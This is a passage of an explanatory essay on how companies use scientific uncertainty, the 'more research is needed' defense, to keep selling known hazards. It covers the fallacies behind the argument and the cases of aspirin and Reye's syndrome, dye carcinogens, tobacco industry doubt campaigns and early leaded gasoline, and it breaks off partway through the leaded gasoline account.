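# Scientific uncertainty as a corporate justification for continuing known hazards

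## What is the "more research is needed" defense?

The *more-research defense* is the argument that the science on a product's harm is unsettled, so the product should stay in use, unrestricted, until more research settles the question. Manufacturers often make this argument when evidence of harm appears. Industries have used it since the early twentieth century to answer health concerns about products as different as lead paint, dyes, plastics and medicines.

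Aspirin makers used this defense in the early 1980s against evidence linking aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a disease that strikes children during or after a viral infection. Doctors in the United States reported 555 cases in 1980, and about one child in three died. By then, four studies had found that children with flu or chicken pox who took aspirin were more likely to develop the disease, and the Centers for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, alerted the medical profession. Michaels and Monforton (2005) recount in *Manufacturing Uncertainty* that the industry listed 17 flaws in the studies and insisted on more reliable ones. It also paid for a public service announcement that no medication "has been proven to cause Reye's". The White House budget office helped it delay mandatory warning labels, which came in 1986 after a consumer group sued. The country now sees at most a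 handful of cases a year.

Michaels and Monforton write as advocates of regulation, and most of their project's funding came from a trust created by court order in the silicone breast implant litigation. But the announcement is in the industry's own words, and it was arguably true. These studies observe who took aspirin and who fell ill, so even a single study can establish an association, but the cause was still open to argument after four of them, which means the defense can start from a true statement and still go wrong.

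### The argument in steps

1. No one has proved that the product does harm.
2. Action against a product needs proof that it does harm.
3. More research will supply the proof, if there is any to find.
4. So until the research is complete, people go on using the product.

If no one has proved that a product is harmful, it may still be either harmful or harmless. That uncertainty is compatible with either selling the product or suspending sales during further study. A critic can use the same facts to argue for suspension: no one has proved the product safe, selling it requires proof of safety, and more research will supply that proof, so sales should stop until then. A product can be both "not proved harmful" and "not proved safe" at the same time, and the same study might resolve both questions. The two arguments differ only on which course of action needs proof, which laboratory results cannot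 settle.

A lack of proof that a product is harmful justifies continued sale only if pausing sales counts as an action that needs proof and selling does not. But selling is also an action. Continued sale may still deserve the benefit of the doubt, because the product is useful or because people should be free to sell what no one has shown to be harmful. Those are arguments about trade-offs and rights, and the company would have to make them openly. Michaels complained in a Project Syndicate column that companies avoid this debate by keeping attention on gaps in the science.

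Governments have used uncertainty both to keep restrictions and to remove them. Freudenburg's *SCAMming environmental policy* compares two American decisions from December 2004. On December 21, a federal task force "could not be sure" that prescription drugs from Canada would be safe, and recommended that importing them remain illegal. The next day, the Forest Service decided that it could not be sure logging would harm the environment, and dropped a requirement for environmental impact statements in its forest plans. Freudenburg argues that most studies end in "maybe", so the outcome often depends on what an agency does when it does not know.

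Uncertainty alone is not enough to justify either banning a product or selling it, so critics of industry can misuse it too. Michaels and Monforton concede that activists can turn the weighing of risks and benefits into a demand for certainty that a new technology will do no harm, and so hold back technologies that would have helped people.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson named the two faulty inferences in this defense in *Fallacies of risk* (2004; excerpted in Curry 2013). The *proof-seeking fallacy* is to conclude from "there is no scientific proof that X is dangerous" that "no action should be taken against X". The *delay fallacy* is to conclude from "if we wait we will know more about X" that "no decision about X should be made now". Hansson considered the delay fallacy one of the most dangerous fallacies of risk because there is always more to learn, whatever the stage of a decision.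 Anyone can therefore use the argument at any time, while any harm continues.

More research may also fail to settle the matter. New results often open new questions, as Hansson notes, and science cannot answer some questions, at least not soon. *The Delay Game* (Sass and Rosenberg, 2011), a report for the environmental advocacy group NRDC, describes the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) attempt to update a 1987 health assessment of trichloroethylene, a solvent for degreasing metal. The agency began in 1989 and published a draft in 2001. Chemical companies attacked the draft, as did the Departments of Defense and Energy, which together had about 1,400 contaminated sites to clean up. By the report's count, the EPA had been trying to finish for 22 years by 2011. According to the report, companies routinely ask a regulator to wait for one more study, which then gives the regulator more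 to analyze and seldom ends the dispute.

People can make the argument in good faith or to buy time. *Manufactured doubt* is doubt that someone produces or exaggerates to delay action. A 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch, written by a public relations specialist at the cigarette makers' Tobacco Institute, described a "holding strategy" that included promoting research as "the only way to resolve the question of health hazard". Judging whether a speaker is sincere requires separate evidence, but even when the speaker is sincere, uncertainty about a hazard does not by itself justify continuing to sell the product.

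### Five things that can be uncertain

"The science is unsettled" is vague because at least five separate questions about a product can be open, and different disciplines work on them. One discipline can finish its work while another has barely begun. According to the National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025), part of a handbook for American judges, exposure scientists estimate how much of a substance entered the body, toxicologists study what a given dose does and how, and epidemiologists look for changes in disease across populations.

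- *Does the harm exist?* Can the substance cause this disease in anyone at all? Lawyers call this general causation.
- *By what mechanism?* Researchers can establish that something causes a disease long before they understand how. In 1854 the physician John Snow mapped the homes of cholera victims in London, traced the outbreak to one water source and recommended removing the handle of its pump. The identification of the cholera bacterium lay some 30 years ahead. Austin Bradford Hill, the epidemiologist who helped link smoking to lung cancer, held that one cannot insist on a plausible mechanism, since what seems plausible depends on the biology of the day.
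- *At what dose?* Even water is toxic in large enough quantities, so the *dose-response relation* matters: how the harm changes as exposure rises, including whether any exposure is harmless. This question is peculiarly hard to close. Regulators commonly aim for risks somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin (2025), in *Reference Guide on Toxicology*, point out that such risks usually lie well below what studies of human populations can measure. Scientists have to extrapolate from high doses or from animals, and a company can always dispute the extrapolation.
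- *How large is the harm?* The toll depends on how many people meet which dose, and for how long. Two experts can agree on what a milligram does and disagree widely about the number of deaths.
- *Who or what caused a given case?* Lawyers call this specific causation. Toxicological studies by themselves can rarely establish that a chemical caused one person's disease, though there are exceptions, such as lead and carbon monoxide poisoning, where a blood test can reveal the culprit. A company can therefore admit that its product causes cancer and still deny that it caused this worker's cancer.

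A firm that loses the argument on one of these questions can move to another. Sass and Rosenberg describe this retreat as the "Four Dog Defense": my dog does not bite; my dog bites, but it didn't bite you; my dog bit you, but it didn't hurt you; my dog hurt you, but it wasn't my fault. Each line concedes what the previous one denied, but the firm still recommends leaving the product alone.

Michaels and Monforton document an example from the dye industry involving two related chemicals. In 1973 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, moved to control a group of carcinogens that included benzidine and dichlorobenzidine (DCB). The trade association accepted that benzidine caused bladder cancer in people but opposed the rule with an argument about dose, saying that every case it knew of involved workers from before safer procedures were adopted.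 Manufacturers still denied that the less-studied DCB caused any harm. They told OSHA that "not a single case" of cancer was attributable to it, although several published studies had found that it caused cancer in animals. The Upjohn Company had switched its Connecticut plant from benzidine to DCB in the mid-1960s. When workers who had handled both chemicals developed bladder cancer, it disputed the cause of those cases, attributing them to benzidine.

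Upjohn may well have been right about those workers. But it could not infer that DCB was safe, because its employees had not worked with DCB long enough to develop a recognizable excess of cancer from DCB alone. By 1985, cancers were appearing among people who had joined the plant after benzidine was gone. Ten years later, a study found an eight-fold excess of bladder cancer in that group.

### Error and proof

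Much of the dispute turns on a few pairs of terms that people easily run together.

A *hazard* is something that can cause harm; the *risk* is how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. A sealed drum of benzidine is a hazard, but the risk is close to zero until someone opens it. A critic who proves that a hazard exists therefore still has to show how large the risk is, because a company can call the risk "tiny" without disputing the hazard.

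A *false positive* treats a harmless product as harmful. A warning on aspirin bottles would have been one if aspirin had turned out to have nothing to do with Reye's syndrome. A *false negative* treats a harmful product as harmless, as when aspirin was sold without the warning. Hansson observes that scientists generally consider false positives much worse, but that the reverse is often true in managing risks, since believing a highly toxic substance to be harmless can lead to deaths. Philosophers discuss the likelihood and consequences of such errors as *inductive risk*. A scientist who says "not yet proved" may be applying a standard that suits a journal but is poorly suited to deciding whether a product needs a warning label.

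The *burden of proof* is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The US Department of Labor used to decide in a coal miner's favor when the evidence on a claim for black lung benefits was evenly balanced, under what it called the "true doubt" rule. In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries et al* (1994), Justice O'Connor wrote for the Supreme Court majority that the claimant bears the burden, so the miner loses in such cases.

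The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be, as distinct from who must provide it. Evidence that shows a claim is more likely true than not can still fall short if the law requires "clear and convincing" proof. The more-research defense puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects harm and sets the standard near certainty.

"No evidence of harm" means that nobody has found harm, perhaps because nobody has looked, while "evidence of no harm" means that somebody looked in a way that would probably have found it. In 1974, after workers at vinyl chloride plants developed a rare liver cancer, the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton advised the plastics industry to say of the industry's preferred exposure limit that "it has not been demonstrated that a health hazard exists". Michaels and Monforton report that the firm privately reminded its client that nobody had shown the limit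 to be safe either.

Suppose a substance gives one in every 1,000 workers a cancer they would not otherwise get. In a plant with 300 workers, the chance of seeing no case at all is 0.999 to the power of 300, or about 74 percent, so a manager's truthful report of a clean record is very weak evidence of safety. With 3,000 workers and enough years for the disease to develop, that chance drops to about 5 percent, and a clean record becomes meaningful evidence. According to Michaels and Monforton, employers facing OSHA often cited the absence of excess disease among their own staff, but generally had not done a study that could detect anything less than an overwhelming effect. Eaton and colleagues estimate that, before recent European and American reforms, less than 1 percent of chemicals in commerce had a full safety assessment.

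### When a hazard counts as known

A *known hazard* is one with enough evidence, even without proof, that a reasonable person would act on it. American drug law uses this kind of threshold. In its labeling rule, the FDA (2008), the federal agency that regulates medicines, gives "reasonable evidence" of a causal association as the standard for adding a warning. *Causality Assessment in Premarketing Drug Clinical Trials* notes that the agency's 2010 rule for reporting serious side effects in drug trials requires "evidence to suggest" a causal link. Public Citizen, the consumer group behind the aspirin lawsuit, argued that companies should be allowed to add some warnings on even weaker evidence, so that doctors and patients learn of a danger early.

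The definition leaves some room for dispute because "act" can mean anything from a label to a ban, and a reasonable person might want a label on the basis of four studies but far more evidence before a ban. Whether a hazard counts as known also depends on the evidence people had when they decided, so later discoveries cannot make an earlier decision negligent. By that test, aspirin was a known hazard for children with flu in 1980, when the evidence was already good enough for the country's public health agency to warn doctors. Hill told the Royal Society of Medicine in 1965 that all scientific work is incomplete, but that this does not give anyone "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have".

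Four longer disputes are the standard historical cases. Cigarette makers contested the link between smoking and lung cancer for almost half a century. Makers of leaded gasoline kept selling it while its safety for the public remained unproven. Asbestos producers defended chrysotile, or white asbestos, as safe to use, and some still do. Exxon's own scientists studied global warming while the company stressed in public that the science was uncertain.

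## How did cigarette makers keep the link to cancer in dispute?

For more than forty years, American cigarette makers maintained that nobody had proved that smoking causes lung cancer. The claim was arguable when they first published it together in January 1954, but they kept making it long after scientists had stopped debating it. Leaks and lawsuits in the 1990s made public millions of pages from their files, which record what their researchers, lawyers and publicists told one another during those years.

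### What scientists knew, and when

By 1900 doctors had published only about 140 cases of lung cancer, according to Robert Proctor's *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link*. *Medicine and the Public*, a history of British policy on smoking, reports that lung cancer incidence among men over 45 rose sixfold between 1930 and 1945. Better diagnosis might have explained some of the rise. Other possible explanations included tar from newly surfaced roads, industrial smoke and poison gas from the First World War.

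In 1950, researchers published five studies linking lung cancer to cigarettes. They used the case-control method, which involves asking people with a disease and similar people without it about their past. In London, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male patients who had other diseases. Two of the men with lung cancer were nonsmokers, compared with 27 of the others. In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham found that 96.5 percent of 605 men with lung cancer had smoked at least moderately heavily for many years, compared with 73.7 percent of other male patients. The weakness of such studies is that they rely on memory, and men with lung cancer may recall their smoking differently from other patients.

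In 1953 Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger reported that they had painted tar from cigarette smoke onto the shaved backs of mice, and that 44 percent of the animals developed cancer. *Life* gave the story several pages, and Graham told *Time* that the case was now proved "beyond any doubt". That was too strong, since mouse skin may not respond to tar as human lungs do, but the experiment did counter the objection that the evidence was only statistical.

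Cohort studies dealt with the problem of memory by recording the habits of healthy people first and then waiting to see who fell ill. *Epidemiological science and cancer control* describes the 40,701 British doctors whom Doll and Hill followed. In their first results, from 1954, all 36 men who had died of lung cancer were smokers, and the death rate rose with the amount smoked. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society, who ran a larger study, concluded that year that the link was proven "beyond a reasonable doubt". By the end of the decade, pathologists had also found precancerous changes in the airways of smokers who died of other causes, and chemists had identified several dozen carcinogens in cigarette smoke.

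In January 1964, an expert committee appointed by the US Surgeon General concluded from a review of more than 7,000 publications that smoking causes lung cancer in men. It estimated that the average smoker's risk was nine to ten times a nonsmoker's, and a heavy smoker's at least twenty times.

People still disagree about when scientists settled the question. Proctor, who has testified for smokers suing the industry, thinks the case was complete by the end of the 1950s and calls the 1964 report an anticlimax. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who tried the government's fraud case against the industry, dated the consensus to 1964. Allan Brandt, a historian who testified for the government in that trial, conceded under questioning that "there was a group of skeptics" into the 1960s, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trial Focuses on History of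 Smoking-Cancer Link*. The skeptics included the statistician Ronald Fisher, who suspected that the same genes might dispose people both to smoke and to get cancer. It is fairer to hold the companies to the later date, because it allows for the ten years in which a minority of scientists still considered the link "not proven".

### The plan of December 1953

Cigarette makers' share prices fell after the mouse experiment. On December 14, 1953, the heads of the largest companies except Liggett met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They hired Hill and Knowlton, the public relations firm that would advise the plastics industry on vinyl chloride twenty years later. The firm's head, John Hill, convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*.

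The companies also agreed not to compete on safety. In *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit quoted a planning memo from the firm, which records that no company would advertise filters, toasting or anything else as making its brand "less likely to cause you-know-what". Without that promise, competition might have undone the plan, because advertising one cigarette as safer would have implied that the other brands were dangerous. Competing on safety was tempting. Proctor quotes one company's research director, speaking in confidence that month, on how "wonderful" it would be to be "first to produce a cancer-free cigarette".

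On January 4, 1954, the companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated 43 million readers. The companies said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and added, "we believe the products we make are not injurious to health". They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

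The statement about proof was defensible in 1954, but the one about belief is much harder to defend. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, surveyed the cancer research for the company's senior managers. He told them that clinical data were bearing out the suspected link, and that the animal experiments "would seem to indicate the presence of carcinogens". Researchers at Brown and Williamson, another large manufacturer, had found the carcinogen benzpyrene in smoke in 1952. In the summer of 1953 the American Tobacco Company commissioned secret animal tests to learn whether the tobacco or the cigarette paper was causing cancer. The tests showed that it was the tobacco, and the result circulated only privately.

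Teague's wording is cautious, and none of this evidence proves that smoking causes cancer in people. But it was enough for the companies to know that cigarettes were a hazard, and it justified at least a warning, yet they reassured smokers instead.

### What the research committee was for

The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954 to carry out the promised research, and later renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research. A board of outside scientists awarded its ordinary grants, many of them for basic disease research that had little to do with cigarettes. The committee's scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, repeatedly told the public that the link was "not proven".

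The committee also paid for "special projects", which the industry's lawyers helped to choose. According to the court of appeals, these projects were meant to produce favorable results and expert witnesses for lawsuits and to support the industry's public statements. Other money went through accounts that the lawyers ran. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Lisa Bero names two law firms, Covington and Burling and Jacob and Medinger, that funded studies of how heredity, stress and low-protein diets affect health. Each of these studies could suggest a cause of disease other than smoking. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, a 1995 article in the American Medical Association's journal based on internal industry papers, concludes that scientific merit played little role in the choice of outside projects.

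The individual studies could have been sound. Bero reports that the methods of industry-sponsored research in general are not consistently worse than those of other research, although its results favor the sponsor more often. Sponsors can produce this bias by choosing which questions to study and which results to publish. For example, cigarette makers can make smoking look like just one of many possible causes of disease by funding many sound studies of stress and heart disease, then quoting them without disclosing who paid.

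Putting lawyers in charge also helped because companies can often withhold communications with their lawyers from opponents in lawsuits. Lawyers at Brown and Williamson screened scientific reports from affiliated companies abroad with this in mind. In February 1986 the company's counsel, J. K. Wells, advised that its parent, British American Tobacco, should get good legal counsel and "cease producing information" helpful to plaintiffs in Canada, Germany, Brazil and elsewhere. Wells said this was the only way for the parent to keep damaging information out of Brown and Williamson's files.

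*Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), from the same journal, reasons from such steering that if the company had really been unconvinced that smoking causes disease, it would have had no reason to fear new research, which it would have expected to clear the product. The inference is good but incomplete, because a company that sincerely thought its product harmless could still fear a false positive that a plaintiff's lawyer would use in court. Filling that gap requires knowing what people in the company believed, which several of them recorded in writing.

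### Three memos and the public line

On July 17, 1963, Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown and Williamson, wrote an internal memo on how the industry should respond to the Surgeon General's report, which came out six months later. Merrell Williams, who worked for one of the company's law firms, later took a copy along with thousands of other pages. These papers, now known as the Brown and Williamson documents, reached Congress and Stanton Glantz, a professor and anti-smoking campaigner in San Francisco. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* reproduces long extracts from the memo.

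Yeaman wrote in the memo, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." He listed lung cancer among the charges he assumed the Surgeon General's committee would make, and added that the industry disputed them. Frontline therefore overstates the memo when it also reads it as an admission that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Yeaman's own opinion was that one would hope to prove that nothing in smoke causes cancer, but "the odds are greatly against success in that effort".

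He recommended that the industry stop repeating Little's "not proven", pay for massive research into lung cancer, and voluntarily put a warning on the packet. The industry did none of this at the time. A Hill and Knowlton script from the year before, quoted in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, had set out its public position. The script listed viruses, air pollution, an aging population and better diagnosis as possible reasons for the rise in lung cancer, and cautioned that none of them was necessarily "the final answer".

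The most quoted sentence in the dispute, "Doubt is our product", comes from an unsigned nine-page Brown and Williamson paper from 1969. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* offers an educated guess that Robert Pittman, a brand marketing supervisor, wrote it on the orders of John Burgard, the executive vice president for sales and public relations. The paper calls doubt the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and of establishing a controversy. The company then designed advertisements for its Kool brand with text about smoking and disease alongside the picture, and tested them on focus groups.

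The paper is very clear evidence of strategy, but weaker evidence that its writers knew they were deceiving anyone. The objectives filed with it include removing the "false conviction" that smoking causes lung cancer, and exposing the greatest "libel and slander" ever perpetrated against a product. These read like the words of salesmen who believed their own side, or had at least stopped asking whether it was right. By 1969, though, their company's top lawyer had thought for six years that smoking probably did cause lung cancer.

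Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote the "holding strategy" memo on May 1, 1972, for the institute's president, Horace Kornegay. He wrote that the strategy had consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He also discussed a new campaign that, as SourceWatch quotes the memo, would persuade people that other explanations were "at least as probable" as smoking. One explanation was that smokers differ from nonsmokers in heredity and temperament, and the other was that pollution, viruses, food additives and hazards at work contribute to the diseases people blame on cigarettes. This is a much larger claim than "not proven". A person can withhold judgment without any evidence, but calling two explanations equally probable requires weighing the evidence for each, and by 1972 the evidence had long favored smoking as the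 cause.

The institute was making the same kind of case to the public. Its 1972 film *Smoking and Health: The Need to Know* reached hundreds of thousands of people, including high school students. The following year the institute hired market researchers to question audiences before and after a screening. The share who agreed that smoking causes lung cancer fell from 74.9 to 57.1 percent. The researchers measured opinion just after the film, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. But the institute had checked whether its film made people less likely to believe something true, and Proctor reports that one of its staff was happy with the result.

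The whole campaign's effect on smoking is harder to determine. American consumption recovered from its 1953 dip and kept growing until 1982, when it peaked at about 630 billion cigarettes a year. Proctor takes the recovery as a sign that the campaign worked, but addiction and a great deal of ordinary advertising also contributed.

### What Judge Kessler found

In 1999 the US government sued nine manufacturers and the industry's two trade bodies under a law against racketeering, crime carried on through an organization. It accused them of conspiring to defraud smokers. The trial began in 2004 and lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. On August 17, 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled for the government in an opinion with more than 4,000 findings of fact.

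Kessler found that the companies had falsely denied that smoking causes disease, that nicotine is addictive and that they designed cigarettes to keep people addicted. She also found that they had lied about marketing to young people, the benefits of "light" cigarettes and the danger of secondhand smoke, and had suppressed research. The government failed to prove that the companies deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. Kessler found that Liggett, which had admitted that smoking causes cancer and cooperated with the authorities, had left the conspiracy.

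Kessler accepted that scientists had reached no consensus before 1964, but still found that the campaign of falsehood began in the 1950s. The two findings are compatible because fraud depends on what the speaker knows. Even if the scientific question was still open, the companies were lying when they denied any link while acknowledging one in their own files.

The companies told the Supreme Court that their statements were opinions in a continuing scientific dispute, and that nobody had shown that any individual said something he believed was false. The second argument raises a real difficulty, because a company has not obviously lied if one of its chemists knows a statement is false but a publicist in another building makes it in good faith. The court of appeals shared some of that doubt but held that it did not need to settle the matter, because many of the statements came from chief executives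 and heads of research, and Kessler had been entitled to infer that such people knew what their own companies had found. In 2009 the court upheld the finding of liability in nearly every respect. The U.S. Department of Justice noted in its brief, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, that the companies did not contest any finding of fact on appeal, although their lawyer said they did not agree with the findings.

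The companies paid no damages in this case. The court of appeals had ruled during the trial that the racketeering law did not allow the government to take their past profits. Kessler instead ordered them to publish corrections, and they spent 16 years fighting the order to display these in shops, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al*. The signs were due to hang in nearly 200,000 stores from October 2023 to June 2025.

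### "Everyone knew but no one had proof"

Smokers and their families still sue, but the companies no longer dispute that cigarettes are harmful. They now argue that nearly everyone already knew this by the 1950s, so people who smoked and fell ill have only themselves to blame. *Some Academics Quietly Take Side Jobs Helping Tobacco Companies In Court* (KFF Health News) describes a political scientist, John Geer, who supported this account as an expert witness. Some historians testify that doctors still had honest doubts well after the 1950s, which would excuse the companies for saying there was "no proof". The title of Proctor's *Everyone knew but no one had proof* (2006) summarizes the combined position in hostile but accurate terms.

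The defense applies two standards of proof to the same hazard. It holds that rumor and newspaper stories gave smokers enough warning to make the risk their own responsibility. It also holds that the company, which had those stories along with its own chemists, its own animal tests and every published study, did not have enough evidence to be obliged to act or even to warn. These claims do not strictly contradict each other, because people can believe something on slight evidence before anyone proves it, and jokes about "coffin nails" are older than any study.

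The industry's claim that everyone knew is also historically doubtful. When the pollster George Gallup asked Americans in 1954 whether smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, 41 percent said yes. In 1960 only a third of American doctors agreed that it should be considered a major cause. The claim is stronger for people who started smoking later, since three-quarters of the institute's test audience in 1973 accepted the link before they saw the film. But those who knew did so despite the companies, which had spent two decades and a great deal of money trying to persuade them otherwise.

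Yeaman noted in 1963 that cigarette makers had already won all but one of the smokers' lawsuits decided so far, by arguing that the smoker had accepted the risk. They made this argument, which assumes that smokers knew of the danger, while telling smokers that there might be none. Yeaman proposed a warning on the packet partly because he thought it would secure the defense for the future. He was less sure that the defense would work against people who had started smoking before there was a warning. A jury might agree that such a smoker had been careless, he wrote, and still decide that "he was lulled by the seller".

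## How did leaded gasoline stay on sale while its safety was unproven?

Few people choose to breathe car exhaust, as Nriagu (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, so the makers of leaded gasoline could not argue, as cigarette makers could, that people had accepted the risk. The additive, tetraethyl lead, stops engine knock, the rattle of fuel burning too fast in the cylinder. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors (GM) discovered this in December 1921. Fuel needed less than a tenth of one percent of the additive, which cost about a penny a gallon. Without knock, carmakers could build engines that got more work out of each gallon. But the lead left through the exhaust as fine dust, and doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous.

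### Warnings before the first sale

In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that leaded gasoline could be "a serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably hang low over busy roads. An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments. The head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year, and that ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it endangered people. He preferred to rely on the industry for data. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, reconstruct this exchange from government archives. The division head was proposing to test the fuel on the public, which was a poor test because lead builds up in the body slowly and its early symptoms resemble those of many other illnesses.

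In December 1922 the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked Pierre du Pont, whose company was to make the additive, whether anyone had considered its effects on public health. Midgley replied that the question had received "very serious consideration", although "no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead for anyone to detect. By the following year he had taken a long vacation in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. Sales began on February 1, 1923.

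### The deaths of 1924 and the animal study

In September 1923 GM arranged to pay for a study in which the US Bureau of Mines, a federal agency, would expose animals to exhaust from leaded fuel. At GM's request, the Bureau agreed not to issue progress reports to the press. In June 1924 GM also got the right to see manuscripts before publication for "comment and criticism". That August the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, a new company through which GM and its partners sold the additive, had the wording changed to "comment, criticism, and approval". Bureau staff left the word "lead" out of their letters to one another in case the letters leaked.

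In the last week of October 1924, five of the 49 men making tetraethyl lead at Bayway, New Jersey, died, and another 35 developed tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. The plant belonged to Standard Oil of New Jersey, which later became Exxon. Its chief chemist told reporters that "these men probably went insane because they worked too hard." Reporters soon learned of earlier deaths at GM's plant in Dayton, Ohio, and at DuPont's in Deepwater, New Jersey, which the workers called the House of the Butterflies because of the insects they hallucinated. Speakers at a conference the next year counted 11 to 15 deaths in total, while Kovarik (1994), in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, counts at least 17. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded gasoline.

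The Bureau of Mines released its preliminary findings the day after the last Bayway victim died. It called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote".

The deaths and the animal study concerned different hazards. The workers had breathed concentrated tetraethyl lead, whereas drivers bought it diluted about a thousand times, and pedestrians would be exposed only to the dust from the exhaust. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and the fuel's best-known critic, at first confused these exposures and warned that a faulty car could cause "mania" along Fifth Avenue, but he corrected himself within days. The deaths therefore did not show that exhaust was dangerous, but the Bureau's study was also weak evidence that it was safe. Cecil Drinker, a public health professor at Harvard, called the report "inadequate". Critics said that the Bureau had used too few animals for too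 short a time, and *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) adds that they also complained that it had kept the cages well ventilated and let no lead dust accumulate. Because the company could veto publication, outsiders could not know whether a bad result would have been published.

### One day in Washington

Ethyl suspended sales on May 5, 1925, after selling about 300 million gallons of treated fuel. On May 20, Cumming brought industry, labor and public health experts together in Washington. According to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Cumming began by admitting that no federal law would let him restrict the fuel even if it proved harmful. Henderson replied that there would be such a law if gasoline were a food.

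That spring Henderson had forecast that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed. At the conference he estimated how much lead people would inhale. Street air in New York held about one part of carbon monoxide in 10,000, and he calculated that a car burning leaded fuel would emit about 1.4 milligrams of lead with every liter of carbon monoxide. A man breathing 4,000 to 5,000 liters of air in ten hours would therefore inhale about half a liter of carbon monoxide and roughly half a milligram of lead. Henderson had not measured any lead in the street, and he admitted that some of it would stick in the muffler, but his estimate was about half the daily dose that one expert thought would almost certainly cause poisoning in time.

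Robert Kehoe, a young Cincinnati physician whom GM had hired the year before, presented the company's studies of exposed men. He had found lead in the excreta of men who worked with the fuel, but also in those of men from a city where, he said, the fuel had never been on sale. David Edsall of Harvard thought something must have gone wrong with this comparison group and that the results could not be accepted. Kehoe himself said he did not regard his data on the men "as conclusive in any way". But he promised that if anyone showed "that an actual hazard exists", Ethyl would stop distributing leaded gasoline "from that moment". Until then, he argued, nobody should discard so useful a product "on the basis of opinions".

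Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon of gasoline go 50 percent further. He said the company could not act on "a remote probability" and that only "proofs of the facts" should stop it. M. Touart, a hospital director who had treated workers poisoned by the additive, said the fuel was "under suspicion" and the companies should therefore withhold it "until it is conclusively shown that it is not poisonous".

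Howard and Touart each wanted conclusive proof from the other side, which nobody could have supplied in 1925. Edsall took a more useful position. He thought the evidence already showed a hazard and only its size was unknown. But the only way he could see to measure it was to study large numbers of people for a long time while the fuel was in general use around them. If he was right, a ban would prevent researchers from finding out whether it was necessary. An industrial hygiene official from Pennsylvania used this argument against a halt. Haven Emerson, a public health professor at Columbia, answered that researchers could supply a few garages with the fuel without putting it back on general sale. That would have been a good way to study garage workers, who faced the most dust, but it could not have shown how smaller doses affect a child over many years.

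Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on lead poisoning, asked the chemists to find a substitute. Midgley had told chemists that April that tetraethyl lead was "the only material available", but a substitute existed that would have cost far more. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that in 1921 he had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car fueled by a blend of gasoline and 30 percent alcohol, and had praised alcohol for preventing knock. He objected then to the price, about two dollars a gallon for alcohol from farm waste.

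Emerson and New York's health commissioner drafted a resolution asking for an expert committee to report by January, and for sales to stop until it did. Howard was inclined to agree that resuming sales would be a mistake, but objected "most strenuously" to the conference saying so. The final version dropped the demand to stop sales and endorsed the company's own temporary halt as wise. The change didn't affect sales in the following months, but it left the company to decide whether to resume them.

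### Kehoe's rule

Alan Loeb, who has written about the history of leaded gasoline, calls the principle behind Kehoe's promise the *Kehoe rule*. Under this rule, the company could sell the product until someone showed an actual hazard, and then had to stop. The public bore the risk while the fuel's safety was unproven. As Nriagu quotes Loeb, "both possible outcomes accommodated Ethyl." If the fuel was harmless, the company had been right to sell it, and if it was harmful, the company could sell it for the many years that proof would take.

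Ethyl's conduct in 1925 gave the promise some credibility. The company suspended sales for about a year without a federal order, although some cities and states had already banned the fuel. But Kehoe did not say what would count as an "actual hazard" or who would decide, and nobody could have held the company to his words. The rule also did not require anyone to look for harm, so it could protect the public only if somebody independent kept looking.

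### Who kept looking

Given seven months, the expert committee examined 252 men in Ohio: 134 drivers and garage workers who had used leaded gasoline, 57 who had not, and 61 men from factories with a known lead dust problem. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that regulations controlled its use (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*).

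They acknowledged that they had studied few people for a short time, and that wider use might make the fuel "more of a hazard". They had observed a slight storage of lead in the body, and warned that over the years even this might lead to poisoning or to "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". They wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the government to ask Congress for money to continue it.

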